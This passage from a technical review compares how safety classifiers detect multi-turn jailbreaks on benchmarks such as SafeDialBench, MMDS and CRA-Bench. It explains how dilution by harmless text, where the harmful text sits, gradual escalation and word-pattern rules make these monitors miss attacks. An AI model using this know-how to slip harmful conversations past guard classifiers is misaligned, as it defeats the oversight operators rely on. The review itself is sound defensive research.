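Sheta and Masoudi chose the threshold with the best F1 on this test and applied it to the real chats. The false-positive rate rose from 8.7% to 90.9%, and from 15.3% to 90.7% with the full history. The real chats scored higher, and they included role-play, emotional discussion and technical instructions, which the artificial chats lacked. The full-history version gives each conversation only one score, so the failure wasn't just due to longer conversations having more chances to cross the threshold.

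Some of the real chats also contained jailbreak templates, which Sheta and Masoudi kept because real services receive such messages. A few of the alarms counted as false may therefore have been correct, but mislabeled chats can hardly explain a rate of 91%. An operator has to set the threshold on its own traffic, because a test on polished artificial chats can produce a misleadingly high AUC and a threshold that blocks almost everyone.

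### Llama Guard 3 on the user's half

Sheta and Masoudi gave Llama Guard 3 the same task, again with user turns only.

| Attacks | User turns scored together | AUC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Human-written | 3 | 0.453 | 8.4% |
| Human-written | All | 0.441 | 6.2% |
| Successful Crescendo | 1 | 0.139 | 0% |
| Successful Crescendo | 3 | 0.148 | 0% |
| Successful Crescendo | All | 0.194 | 0% |

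Llama Guard's AUC was 0.148, which means it rated the ordinary chat as more dangerous than the attack in about 85% of pairs. Reversing the scores wouldn't produce a useful classifier, because the reversed version would flag the blandest conversations and pass people who openly ask for something harmful.

In this test, Llama Guard had to detect a hidden aim from the user's messages alone. It is also meant to check the model's replies, where the harm in a Crescendo conversation usually appears. Sheta and Masoudi therefore treat the result as a mismatch between classifier and task, not as a general weakness of Llama Guard.

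The choice of ordinary chats also matters, which can be checked with the study's own figures. Another 51 Crescendo runs crashed, and Sheta and Masoudi stored each as a single message that openly stated the harmful objective. They excluded these from their main results but also reported totals that include them. By subtraction, Llama Guard's AUC on the 51 open requests was only about 0.50 when it scored the ordinary chats one turn at a time, and it caught 4 of them at a 10% false-positive rate. When it scored all of a chat's turns together, the AUC rose to about 0.78 and it caught 19.

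The 51 messages were identical in both cases, so the improvement must have come from lower scores for the ordinary chats. Evidently, at least a tenth of those chats contained a turn that Llama Guard rated about as unsafe as an open harmful request. Some of these ratings may be errors, and others may be correct detections of content labeled harmless in the study. Either way, the very low AUCs partly reflect high scores for ordinary chats, so they don't measure Llama Guard's general ability to detect multi-turn jailbreaks.

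### Harmless filler against sheer length

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guard models, two of them at two settings, to separate the effect of dilution by harmless text from the effect of input length. They placed a harmful prompt or reply inside harmless Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. As a control, they repeated the harmful text until it filled the same length.

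Average recall fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest with harmless filler, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. Length alone therefore lowered recall by about 18 percentage points, and dilution seems to account for most of the other 33 points lost with filler. The repetition control may understate the effect of length, because it also gives the model more chances to detect the harm.

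The table gives recall with harmless filler for five of the models.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, generative, strict setting | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

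More than half of Llama Guard 3's total decline occurred by 1,024 words, which is well within the length of an ordinary conversation. Its false-positive rate also fell over the full range, from 7.9% to 1.8%. Part of the loss may therefore be a general shift of scores toward "safe", which an operator could partly offset by lowering the threshold for long inputs. WildGuard failed differently, with about 40% of its outputs in an unusable format at the longest length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, one type of detector gave too many false alarms on long inputs.

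Chen and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input, in six of the models. As the filler grew from the shortest to the longest input, the share of attention on the harmful text at the moment of the verdict fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When the researchers hid the filler from the models in inputs of 8,000 words or more, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. This result is stronger evidence for dilution than the attention measurements, because it shows how changing what the model can use affects its verdict.

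Real chat text had a similar effect. With WildChat conversations as filler, the six models' average recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3%.

The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy by splitting the input into pieces, checking each one and flagging the whole input if any piece was unsafe. With 128-word pieces, average F1 rose from 40.2 to 77.4 on the longest inputs but fell slightly, from 82.7 to 81.9, on 256-word inputs. Splitting works here because the harmful text is complete and fits into one piece or a few. Like turn-level scoring, it can therefore miss harm that is spread across many pieces.

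*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested the effect of adding harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests. Adding one passage changed many verdicts, but further passages changed few more, so the paper concluded that length is unlikely to be the main cause. These results can still fit the dilution account. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, probably several times as many as a typical request, so a single passage would already cause much of the dilution.

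The share of changed verdicts that went from correct to wrong rose from 50% with one passage to 75% with ten for Llama Guard 3, and from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4. All the requests were harmful, so a wrong verdict was always "safe". One passage seems to change verdicts in both directions, as unfamiliar input might, while more passages seem to push them toward "safe", as dilution would.

### Where the harmful part stands

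The position of the harmful text can matter even when the amount of filler stays the same. Chen and colleagues placed the harmful text at five points in each input. For user prompts, recall was higher at the beginning and end than in the middle, and the gap grew from 6.7 percentage points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. For replies, the guard models did best when the harmful text came first.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran a similar test while evaluating a new guard model, LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models read a text from left to right and then predict a verdict. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them on the assumption that the text is safe, and again on the assumption that it is unsafe:

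score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means the "unsafe" assumption explains the text better. Because the model has to account for words throughout the text, Lek and colleagues expected it to depend less on one striking phrase or its position.

In one experiment, the decisive cue came first, in the middle or last among increasing amounts of uninformative filler. LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1 at every position. Several conventional guard models got much worse when the cue came earlier in a longer input. If this carries over to conversations, an early turn that establishes the purpose would have too little influence by the time the last question arrives.

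Both studies found that position matters, but they disagree on which position is worst. Chen and colleagues found the beginning of a prompt to be relatively favorable. The studies used different filler, lengths and sets of models, so either pattern may depend on the test. LLaDA-Guard differs from the other models both in how it scores a text and in its ability to read in both directions, and either difference could explain its steadiness.

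### Revealing a prompt piece by piece

In another test, Lek and colleagues showed guard models XSTest prompts from left to right, 10% at a time, and recorded each model's probability of "unsafe" after every step. For the conventional models, this probability often jumped from low to nearly 1 when one fragment appeared, sometimes in harmless prompts. LLaDA-Guard's probability changed more gradually.

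The jumps are consistent with a lexical shortcut, but they aren't errors in themselves. XSTest prompts average only about eight words, according to Chen and colleagues, so each step adds roughly one word, and a single word can decide what a short sentence means. The test would be more informative with conversations, where a purpose can develop over hundreds of words.

Lek and colleagues also counted false alarms on harmless prompts containing one, two or three phrases typical of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. As the number of phrases increased from one to three, false alarms rose from 2 to 12 out of 113 prompts for Granite Guardian, from 0 to 4 for Qwen3Guard and from 0 to 1 for Llama Guard 3. LLaDA-Guard had none. Apart from Granite Guardian's, these differences are too small to rank the classifiers with much confidence.

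### How much the prompt sways a verdict on the reply

A classifier that receives more context also has to use it properly. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe replies and paired each with a safe prompt and an unsafe one. The guard models had to judge only the reply, so their verdict should have been the same both times. The table gives the increase when the prompt changed from safe to unsafe.

| Guard model | Increase in replies labeled unsafe, percentage points | Increase in average probability of "unsafe" |
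|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 | 0.386 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 | 0.292 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 | 0.206 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 | 0.122 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 | 0.138 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 | 0.099 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 | 0.019 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 | 0.008 |

Earlier text clearly affects most of these models, even when their task is to judge only what follows it. In this test, it caused false alarms. In a multi-turn jailbreak, where the earlier messages look innocent, it might instead make a harmful reply look safer, but Lek and colleagues didn't test that case.

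NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate templates for prompts and replies, which Lek and colleagues credit for their near-zero results. But a model that ignored the prompt or rarely flagged any reply would also do well here. An exchange classifier needs to use the conversation to interpret the reply without flagging a safe answer because the question was harmful. Testing that would require both safe replies and harmful replies whose meaning depends on the prompt.

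### When more history helps

More history does help in some settings. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) studies attacks that replace words with a cipher and spread the instructions over several user turns, so one turn may make little sense without the others. Its detector converts a text into a list of numbers and checks whether that list is closer to those of known harmful or harmless examples.

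The detector scored each new user turn alone, then together with all the earlier user turns, and flagged a conversation if any score crossed the threshold. Adding the earlier turns raised recall from 93.7% to 95.8% and lowered the false-positive rate from 51.2% to 22.0%. Changing the threshold alone wouldn't improve both measures.

The detector's training probably contributed to this result. Qiu and Li had adapted it to complete prompts from the same collection, and accumulated turns resemble those prompts more than isolated turns do. A second classifier built on the same numerical representation flagged every conversation, with or without history, at the threshold chosen for complete prompts. Llama Guard 3, which they didn't adapt, had an AUC of only 0.654 on this collection.

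The evidence from other classifiers is mixed. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* compares whole-conversation and turn-by-turn scoring on 2,400 conversations, some of them from MHJ and SafeMTData.

| Classifier | What it scores | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Whole conversation | 11.4% | 6.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Each turn | 29.1% | 23.9% |
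| ShieldGemma | Whole conversation | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| ShieldGemma | Each turn | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Nine small classifiers combined | Whole conversation, up to 512 tokens | 84.5% | 50.8% |
| Nine small classifiers combined | Each turn | 82.0% | 59.7% |

Turn-by-turn scoring made OpenAI's tool catch 17.7 percentage points more attacks, but it also flagged 17.7 points more harmless conversations. ShieldGemma's false alarm rate rose more than its recall. Neither tool became better at telling attacks from harmless conversations, though both seem to do better with less context if judged by recall alone. The combined classifiers did slightly better on both recall and false alarms when given the whole conversation, even though they had to truncate long ones. They were trained only on single prompts, so conversation history doesn't always hurt classifiers that lack multi-turn training.

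A classifier can also use the conversation history without joining all the turns into one text. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* first summarizes each turn separately, using up to 256 tokens per turn. A second stage reads the summaries of the 24 most recent turns and gives one verdict. The detector's training labels apply to whole conversations. This design addresses both dilution and unfamiliar input, so a good result wouldn't show which of the two had been the problem.

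### What the missing replies might add

Sheta and Masoudi left the chatbot's replies out of every condition, so changing the window couldn't show how much the replies matter. Their one-turn Crescendo result can't be due to dilution by other turns, but it could be due to the neutral wording of the user's messages or the absence of the replies that contained the harm. Karne's experiments on softened requests make the wording explanation credible, but they don't rule out the missing replies.

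Comparing the same conversations with and without the chatbot's replies would be more informative, though adding replies also makes the input longer. A third version, with each reply replaced by harmless text of equal length, would control for length. MHJ lacks the replies, but Crescendo conversations could supply them, since the software that generates them uses the chatbot's answers to choose its next question.

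## Benchmark comparisons of guard models on whole conversations

Most benchmarks of whole conversations include the chatbot's replies, which Sheta and Masoudi left out of their tests. Guard models still miss many harmful conversations on these benchmarks. How many they miss depends heavily on which conversations the researchers chose and how much of each one the classifier processed.

### The measured rates

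Most of the rates in the table below come from three studies. In *SpecGuard*, Li and colleagues compared four guard models with a set of hand-written rules. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on MMDS, their own collection of conversations that mix images and text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tests small guard models on synthetic conversations (CRA-Bench) and on attacks that Mishra and colleagues describe as human-written. The last three rows repeat results from the previous two sections.

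Rows are comparable only if they use the same test conversations. The false-positive rates for MMDS are calculated from the published precision and counts. A dash means the study reported no figure.

| Test conversations | Classifier | What it read | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | GuardReasoner 8B | Each exchange alone | 62.7% | 3.0% | 0.851 |
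| SafeDialBench, Chinese | WildGuard 7B | Each exchange alone | 29.2% | 1.2% | 0.865 |
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | BingoGuard 8B | Each exchange alone | 22.4% | 1.2% | 0.712 |
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | ShieldGemma 2B | Each exchange alone | 8.7% | 0.7% | 0.868 |
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | SpecGuard | Whole conversation | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.984 |
| SafeDialBench, English | GuardReasoner 8B | Each exchange alone | 47.5% | 1.8% | 0.730 |
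| SafeDialBench, English | WildGuard 7B | Each exchange alone | 48.8% | 0.9% | 0.831 |
| SafeDialBench, English | BingoGuard 8B | Each exchange alone | 15.9% | 1.8% | 0.636 |
| SafeDialBench, English | ShieldGemma 2B | Each exchange alone | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.901 |
| SafeDialBench, English | SpecGuard | Whole conversation | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.943 |
| SafeMTData | GuardReasoner 8B | Each exchange alone | 58.3% | 6.5% | 0.342 |
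| SafeMTData | WildGuard 7B | Each exchange alone | 53.9% | 2.2% | 0.444 |
| SafeMTData | BingoGuard 8B | Each exchange alone | 5.6% | 7.6% | 0.445 |
| SafeMTData | ShieldGemma 2B | Each exchange alone | 13.5% | 1.7% | 0.816 |
| SafeMTData | SpecGuard | Whole conversation | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.967 |
| MMDS, user's side | Llama Guard 4 12B | Conversation up to the last user message | 7.6% | 0% | – |
| MMDS, user's side | GPT-5-mini | Whole conversation | 60.6% | 0% | – |
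| MMDS, user's side | LLaVAShield 7B | Whole conversation | 91.8% | 0% | – |
| MMDS, chatbot's side | Llama Guard 4 12B | Whole conversation | 17.1% | 2.5% | – |
| MMDS, chatbot's side | GPT-5-mini | Whole conversation | 64.3% | 0.5% | – |
| MMDS, chatbot's side | LLaVAShield 7B | Whole conversation | 87.6% | 1.5% | – |
| MMDS, 129 harmful dialogues | Llama Guard 4 12B | Single turns | 25.6% | – | – |
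| MMDS, 129 harmful dialogues | Qwen3Guard 8B | Text without the images | 15.5% | – | – |
| MMDS, 129 harmful dialogues | LLaVAShield 7B | Whole conversation | 89.9% | – | – |
| CRA-Bench, five attack types | Llama Guard 3 1B | Whole conversation | – | – | 0.996 |
| CRA-Bench, five attack types | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Whole conversation | – | – | 0.992 |
| Human-written attacks, ordinary chats | Llama Guard 3 1B | Whole conversation | – | – | 0.695 |
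| Human-written attacks, ordinary chats | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Whole conversation | – | – | 0.997 |
| MHJ attacks, ordinary chats | Llama Guard 3 | All user turns, no replies | 6.2% | 10% | 0.441 |
| Companion role-play | Llama Guard 3 8B | Conversation up to the judged reply | 23% | 9% | – |
| Companion role-play | Qwen3Guard 8B | Conversation up to the judged reply | 47% | 33% | – |

### Four guard models, one exchange at a time

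The *SpecGuard* comparison is the largest of these. It covers 10,075 dialogues, 5,666 counted as harmful and 4,409 as harmless, with 48,933 turns in total. The four guard models scored the dialogues turn by turn. Li and colleagues ran them with their makers' own templates and didn't retrain or recalibrate any of them. Llama Guard wasn't one of the four.

Recall ranged from 5.6% for BingoGuard on SafeMTData to 62.7% for GuardReasoner on the Chinese dialogues. False-positive rates stayed below 8%. On SafeMTData, BingoGuard flagged a larger share of the harmless dialogues than of the harmful ones.

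SafeDialBench is the fairer test of these models, because some of the apparent misses on SafeMTData may be refusals that the models correctly judged safe. The effect of language varied by model. WildGuard caught far more jailbreaks in English than in Chinese, and GuardReasoner did the opposite.

None of the four models received a whole conversation, so the comparison can't show whether they would have used the earlier turns well.

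### Low recall with a good ranking

ShieldGemma caught only 9% to 14% of the harmful dialogues, but its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.90. The problem looks more like a threshold set too high than an inability to detect the harm. Its false-positive rate on the English dialogues was 0.2%, so an operator could lower the threshold considerably before false alarms became a serious problem.

The AUC also puts a floor under what a lower threshold would achieve. It equals the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. If recall is t at a false-positive rate of f, the curve can't rise above t before that point or above 1 after it, so

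AUC ≤ f × t + (1 − f)

With an AUC of 0.901, recall must be at least 50% at a false-positive rate of 20%, and it is probably a good deal higher. Even 50% is about five times the recall ShieldGemma achieved at its default threshold. But a service couldn't tolerate false alarms on a fifth of its harmless conversations, and the AUC guarantees almost nothing about recall at a false-positive rate of 1% or 2%.

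This argument depends on the AUC and the verdicts coming from the same score, which can't be the case for two of the other models. WildGuard caught 53.9% of the SafeMTData attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.2%. Any score that produced those verdicts would have an AUC of at least 0.539 × 0.978, or 0.527, but the reported AUC is 0.444. For GuardReasoner, the minimum is 0.545 and the reported AUC is 0.342. Li and colleagues presumably used scores for these two models that don't match their verdicts, so their low AUCs on SafeMTData are a poor measure of how well they detect attacks. ShieldGemma's figures are at least consistent with each other.

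### Rules over facts about the conversation

SpecGuard, which is not itself a language model, converts each turn into a list of simple facts, then checks the sequence of facts against ten rules. Of the 15 possible facts, six are about the user's message, seven about the reply and two about the earlier conversation. Examples include that the user is pursuing a harmful objective, that the user wants the chatbot to continue, and that the reply effectively refuses.

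Four of the rules look for a forbidden combination within one turn. For example, the user pursues a harmful objective and asks how to carry it out, and the reply gives procedural detail without refusing. The other six connect two adjacent turns. One of them is

F(H ∧ X(C ∧ D))

H means the user pursues a harmful objective, C means the user asks the chatbot to continue, and D means the reply gives substantive, detailed help without refusing. F means "at some turn" and X means "in the next turn". If H holds in turn 3, and C and D both hold in turn 4, SpecGuard raises an alarm. If turn 4 satisfies neither H nor the combination of C and D, the rule starts over. For longer gaps, SpecGuard relies on the facts about the conversation's history, such as whether an earlier turn established the objective that the user now refers to.

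Every SpecGuard rule requires some help from the chatbot, so a suspicious question alone never triggers an alarm. In a live service, SpecGuard would hold back each reply until it had checked the rules. On a laptop-class processor, the whole process averaged 13.8 milliseconds per turn with four dialogues running in parallel.

Each SpecGuard alarm comes with a record of the rule, the turns and the pieces of text that triggered it, so a reviewer can see why a conversation was flagged, which a bare "unsafe" doesn't allow. Li and colleagues prove that the software applies the rules exactly as written, and in a test on 5,000 random sequences of facts, all 1,652 alarm records reproduced correctly. These guarantees don't cover the earlier step of turning text into facts. That step uses 52 matchers built from Chinese and English word lists, text patterns and features such as numbered steps, and they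 can misread a sentence like any other word-based filter. Li and colleagues concede that people could use the published rules to evade detection.

### How much the cross-turn rules added

Li and colleagues ran the same-turn and cross-turn rules separately on the same facts to find out which rules mattered. The same-turn recall figures below are calculated from the number of detections the cross-turn rules added.

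| Test conversations | F1, same-turn rules | F1, cross-turn rules | F1, all ten | Recall, same-turn rules | Recall, all ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.975 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.899 | 0.930 | 0.942 | 88.3% | 96.9% |
| SafeMTData | 0.877 | 0.859 | 0.939 | 79.7% | 90.7% |

Most of SpecGuard's lead over the guard models comes from its same-turn rules. Those rules alone had a detection rate of 88.3% on the English dialogues, compared with 48.8% for WildGuard, the best guard model. The cross-turn rules also helped, adding 381 correct detections and only 20 false alarms over the three sets.

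SpecGuard's four same-turn rules also use history, so the experiment doesn't show that reading one exchange at a time is enough, even if the classifier reads it well. One of the rules applies when the "active dialogue context" concerns a harmful objective, and that fact can come from an earlier turn. SpecGuard also uses earlier turns to work out what a request to continue refers to. Switching off the cross-turn rules didn't remove any of these facts. A cleaner test would hide the earlier turns while SpecGuard extracts the facts, then run the same four rules again.

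The result supports the narrower claim that in most of these dialogues, at least one reply gave enough detail to identify the violation once the system knew what the conversation was about. An exchange classifier might catch such cases without explicitly reasoning about the order of turns. Conversations in which no single reply gives substantive help would be a harder test, but SpecGuard's rules exclude them by design.

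SpecGuard also avoids the dilution that affects classifiers reading one long text, because its matchers examine at most three neighboring pieces of text at a time. In all three sets, its F1 was slightly higher on dialogues of five or more turns than on those of three or four.

### Whether the rules fit the test too well

Li and colleagues developed the matchers on examples from WildChat, WildGuard's data and the training split of MTID, a set of multi-turn dialogues with hidden malicious intent. They fixed the facts and rules before the evaluation and didn't adjust them for each test set. None of the three test sets appears in the list of development data, so there is no sign of direct leakage.

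SpecGuard still had an advantage because its designers had studied multi-turn jailbreaks, including published accounts of gradual escalation and renewed requests after a refusal, and wrote rules for those patterns. The guard models kept their original training, and WildGuard and ShieldGemma had been trained on single prompts and prompt–reply pairs. This difference in preparation may explain part of the gap.

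The most surprising result is on SafeMTData, where Corll's phrase list caught nothing but SpecGuard, using word patterns, reached 90.7% recall. SpecGuard reads the chatbot's replies, where harmful detail is easier to recognize, which could explain much of the difference. However, SafeMTData's labels don't depend on the replies, while SpecGuard raises an alarm only if it finds detailed help. Either the chatbot gave such help in about nine out of ten of these conversations, or SpecGuard's word patterns sometimes matched other features of the attack dialogues. Having people who didn't write the rules check the individual alarms would help settle this.

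False alarms also varied, from 2.8% of the harmless Chinese dialogues to 10.7% of the English ones, with no change to the rules.

### Conversations that mix images and text

Huang and colleagues built MMDS with a program in which one model plays the attacker, another answers and a third scores the answers. After filtering, they had 756 harmful dialogues based on 348 malicious aims. They added 2,000 harmless dialogues from an existing image-understanding dataset and created further variants. They also trained LLaVAShield, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that gives separate verdicts on the user and the chatbot.

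The comparison covered the 129 test dialogues in which both sides were unsafe. Llama Guard 4, checking single turns, detected 25.6% of them. Qwen3Guard, which reads only text, detected 15.5%, and a classifier that looks only at images detected 14.7%. Together, the three detected 38.8%, counting a dialogue as detected if any of them flagged it. LLaVAShield detected 89.9%.

The attacker could replace a sensitive word with a picture, so Qwen3Guard sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. Its low score therefore doesn't measure how well it handles text conversations. All 129 dialogues were harmful, so the comparison has no false-positive rate.

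More history seems to have made Llama Guard 4 worse. In the larger test of 330 dialogues, it received each conversation up to the last user message and flagged 13 of the 170 harmful ones. Even if all 13 were among the 129 dialogues above, that would be only 10.1%, less than half the share it caught from single turns. Dilution may have contributed, but the task had also changed. Llama Guard 4's template limits the verdict to the last message, while the test labels cover everything the user wrote. Checking turns one at a time produces a verdict on each message.

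In the same study, Llama Guard 4 also missed more than half of the harmful inputs on two single-message tests. On VLGuard, which pairs images with instructions, it caught 48.1% of 1,000 unsafe inputs and flagged only 2 of 558 safe ones. On MM-SafetyBench, it caught an average of 44.5%. The extra turns therefore can't explain all of its misses on MMDS. The subjects and images differ too much between the tests to calculate how much the extra turns reduced detection.

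LLaVAShield's lead is partly due to its training. The same program generated its training and test attacks, often producing several from one malicious aim. The model may therefore have trained on aims and styles that reappeared in the test, although the test dialogues themselves were new. However, it also caught 15 of 16 dialogues that two experts wrote by hand, which is encouraging, though the test was very small.

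A bigger problem is that the harmless dialogues in MMDS come from a different source than the harmful ones. A classifier could learn to separate conversations about understanding pictures from conversations generated by an attack program, without learning much about harm. LLaVAShield had no false alarms on the user's side of the 160 harmless test dialogues, but on 1,000 harmless WildChat conversations it wrongly flagged the user in 15.1% and the chatbot in 13.0%.

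| Test on the user's side | LLaVAShield 7B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall, 600 attacks of the kind in SafeMTData | 87.8% | 53.5% |
| Recall, 2,037 harmful English dialogues from SafeDialBench | 99.1% | 45.9% |
| False-positive rate, 1,000 WildChat conversations | 15.1% | 3.8% |

LLaVAShield's recall stayed high on both outside sets, so its training evidently transfers to other attacks. But it also flagged about four times as many ordinary users as GPT-5-mini did. Without a comparison at the same false-positive rate, we can't tell how much of its higher recall comes from distinguishing attacks more accurately and how much from flagging more conversations overall.

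### Near-perfect scores on CRA-Bench

CRA-Bench controls for two common problems, which are differences in length and in surface features between harmful and harmless conversations. Every conversation has eight user turns, and each harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one that resembles it on the surface. The first version covered three kinds of attack: splitting a request into fragments, wearing down the chatbot's refusals, and collecting personal details that are sensitive in combination. Mishra and colleagues later had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the templates and added two more kinds of attack, one based on a persona and one that surrounds the harmful request with harmless text.

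On the resulting test set, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.996, and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had 0.992. Both read the full transcript, including the replies, and neither had trained on CRA-Bench. Taken at face value, these results would mean that even very small guard models recognize almost every harmful conversation when they can read all of it.

The conversations seem too easy to support that conclusion. In the first version, Mishra and colleagues also tried a crude measure of how far a conversation drifts from its opening topic. This measure does not assess harm, yet its AUC was 0.992 for fragmented requests and 1.000 for attempts to wear down refusals. For personal details it was 0.000, so reversing the score would have separated that group perfectly too. In that group, the harmful conversations targeted invented private people, while their harmless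 twins asked about famous historical figures.

Paraphrasing weakened some of these cues. The AUC of CRA-Net, the paper's own trained detector, fell from 0.993 to 0.829 when the wording became more varied, and to 0.417 on fragmented requests. Some of its original success came from recognizing the templates. The guard models can't have memorized those templates in the same way, but they may still benefit from differences between the twins that wouldn't exist in real traffic.

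### The test on human-written attacks

For a harder test, Mishra and colleagues took 750 gradual-escalation attacks from the CoSafe collection. In the version they used, every attack has three user turns and every conversation in the comparison group has one, so counting turns gives a perfect AUC of 1.0. The comparison group also contains many direct attacks, so a classifier that correctly rated those as harmful would score worse. This probably explains why GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.659 on the original collection.

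The researchers recognized both problems and replaced the comparison group with 222 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had shared online. These chats also had three user turns each. With this new group, Llama Guard 3's AUC was 0.695 and Qwen3Guard's was 0.997.

Llama Guard's figure may understate how well it ranks conversations. If the test used only its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and counted ties as half, then

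AUC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) ÷ 2

With only two possible scores, an AUC of 0.695 would mean that recall exceeded the false-positive rate by 39 percentage points. The only way to raise recall further would be to flag everything, which is consistent with the paper's reported false-positive rate of 100% at 90% recall. Using the probability behind the verdict, instead of the verdict itself, might have given a higher AUC.

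For Qwen3Guard, the paper also gives a false-positive rate of 100% at 90% recall, which conflicts with the model's AUC of 0.997. A classifier that has to flag every harmless chat to reach 90% recall can't have an AUC above 0.95, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The paper doesn't explain the conflict.

Matching the number of turns didn't remove all the differences between the two sources. A simple score combining topic drift, personal details and declining refusals had an AUC of 0.063 on this test. Reversing the score would have raised its AUC to 0.937, slightly above the 0.919 and 0.929 of the two versions of CRA-Net. The ordinary chats apparently changed subject more or mentioned more names, and such features separated them from the attacks almost as well as a working safety classifier would. In an earlier test on the same two sources, the researchers had also removed ordinary chats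 containing unsafe keywords, which makes the two sources easier to tell apart for a classifier that relies on keywords.

Qwen3Guard's success therefore suggests that it can distinguish these attacks from everyday conversation. To show that it can also distinguish them from harmless conversations on the same subjects, the test would need attacks and harmless conversations from one source, preferably written by the same people or models.

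CRA-Net also had the threshold problem. At the threshold that gave 90% recall on synthetic validation data, it caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ordinary chats instead, but their example is very sensitive to small changes in the threshold. One version of CRA-Net flagged all 1,000 ShareGPT chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The paper also reports 90% recall on CRA-Bench at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, although raising a threshold can't increase recall.

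### A benchmark where conversations were easier

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that guard models usually did better on conversations than on single messages. Its benchmark has more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 published safety policies. For each rule, a language model wrote examples that break it and harmless examples on the same topic. This pairing avoids one weakness of MMDS and the human-written test, which take their harmless conversations from other sources.

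The comparison between formats covers code generation and cybersecurity, and includes the 14 guard models with an F1 of at least 0.1. On conversations, 12 of these models had a higher F1 for code generation and 13 had a higher F1 for cybersecurity. The average gain was more than 5%. Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to the additional context from earlier messages and the chatbot's replies.

This is good evidence that conversational context can help a classifier, but these conversations weren't the hardest kind. The user's intent "is gradually revealed over a dialogue", so the text may eventually state what a skilled attacker would leave unsaid. F1 also doesn't show whether the models became more accurate or just flagged more. In a balanced test, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than many of the scores in this benchmark.

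Subject matter had a much larger effect than format. The table gives recall for six of the 19 guard models, with single messages and conversations combined.

| Guard model | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.5% | 69.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 22.7% | 51.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 50.3% | 86.2% |
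| Granite Guardian 3B | 54.6% | 90.0% |

A guard model's recall on a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks could depend largely on which subjects the benchmark covers. To isolate the effect of spreading a request over several turns, researchers would have to test each request both as a single message and spread over a conversation.

In this table, the smallest Llama Guard had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that larger guard models aren't always better. But its recall and F1 imply a precision of 48% to 50% in every subject, and half the examples are unsafe, so its flags were no more accurate than flagging at random. The same model had an AUC of 0.996 on CRA-Bench. The two teams may have run it differently, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that CRA-Bench is easy.

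Across the benchmark, precision was usually higher than recall. On social media content, for example, the 19 guard models averaged 70.1% precision and 47.9% recall. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to miss harmful content rather than block harmless content. Lower thresholds might catch some of the harmful content the models missed, as they probably would for ShieldGemma in the *SpecGuard* test. But on average three in ten flags were already wrong, in a test where half the examples were harmful, so lower thresholds alone would cause many more false alarms.

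## Trials of classifiers rebuilt to judge exchanges or conversations

Several research teams have changed what a classifier reads, what it has learned, or both, which lowering a threshold does not do. Their results help test the explanations for missed jailbreaks. For example, if a classifier catches more attacks without raising more false alarms once it can read the prompt along with the reply, the missing prompt was probably part of the problem. However, most of these redesigns changed several things at once, so it is often unclear which change helped.

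### Where separate input and output classifiers failed

Anthropic has run the most thorough trial. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the chatbot may and may not help with. According to Anthropic, they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two gaps.

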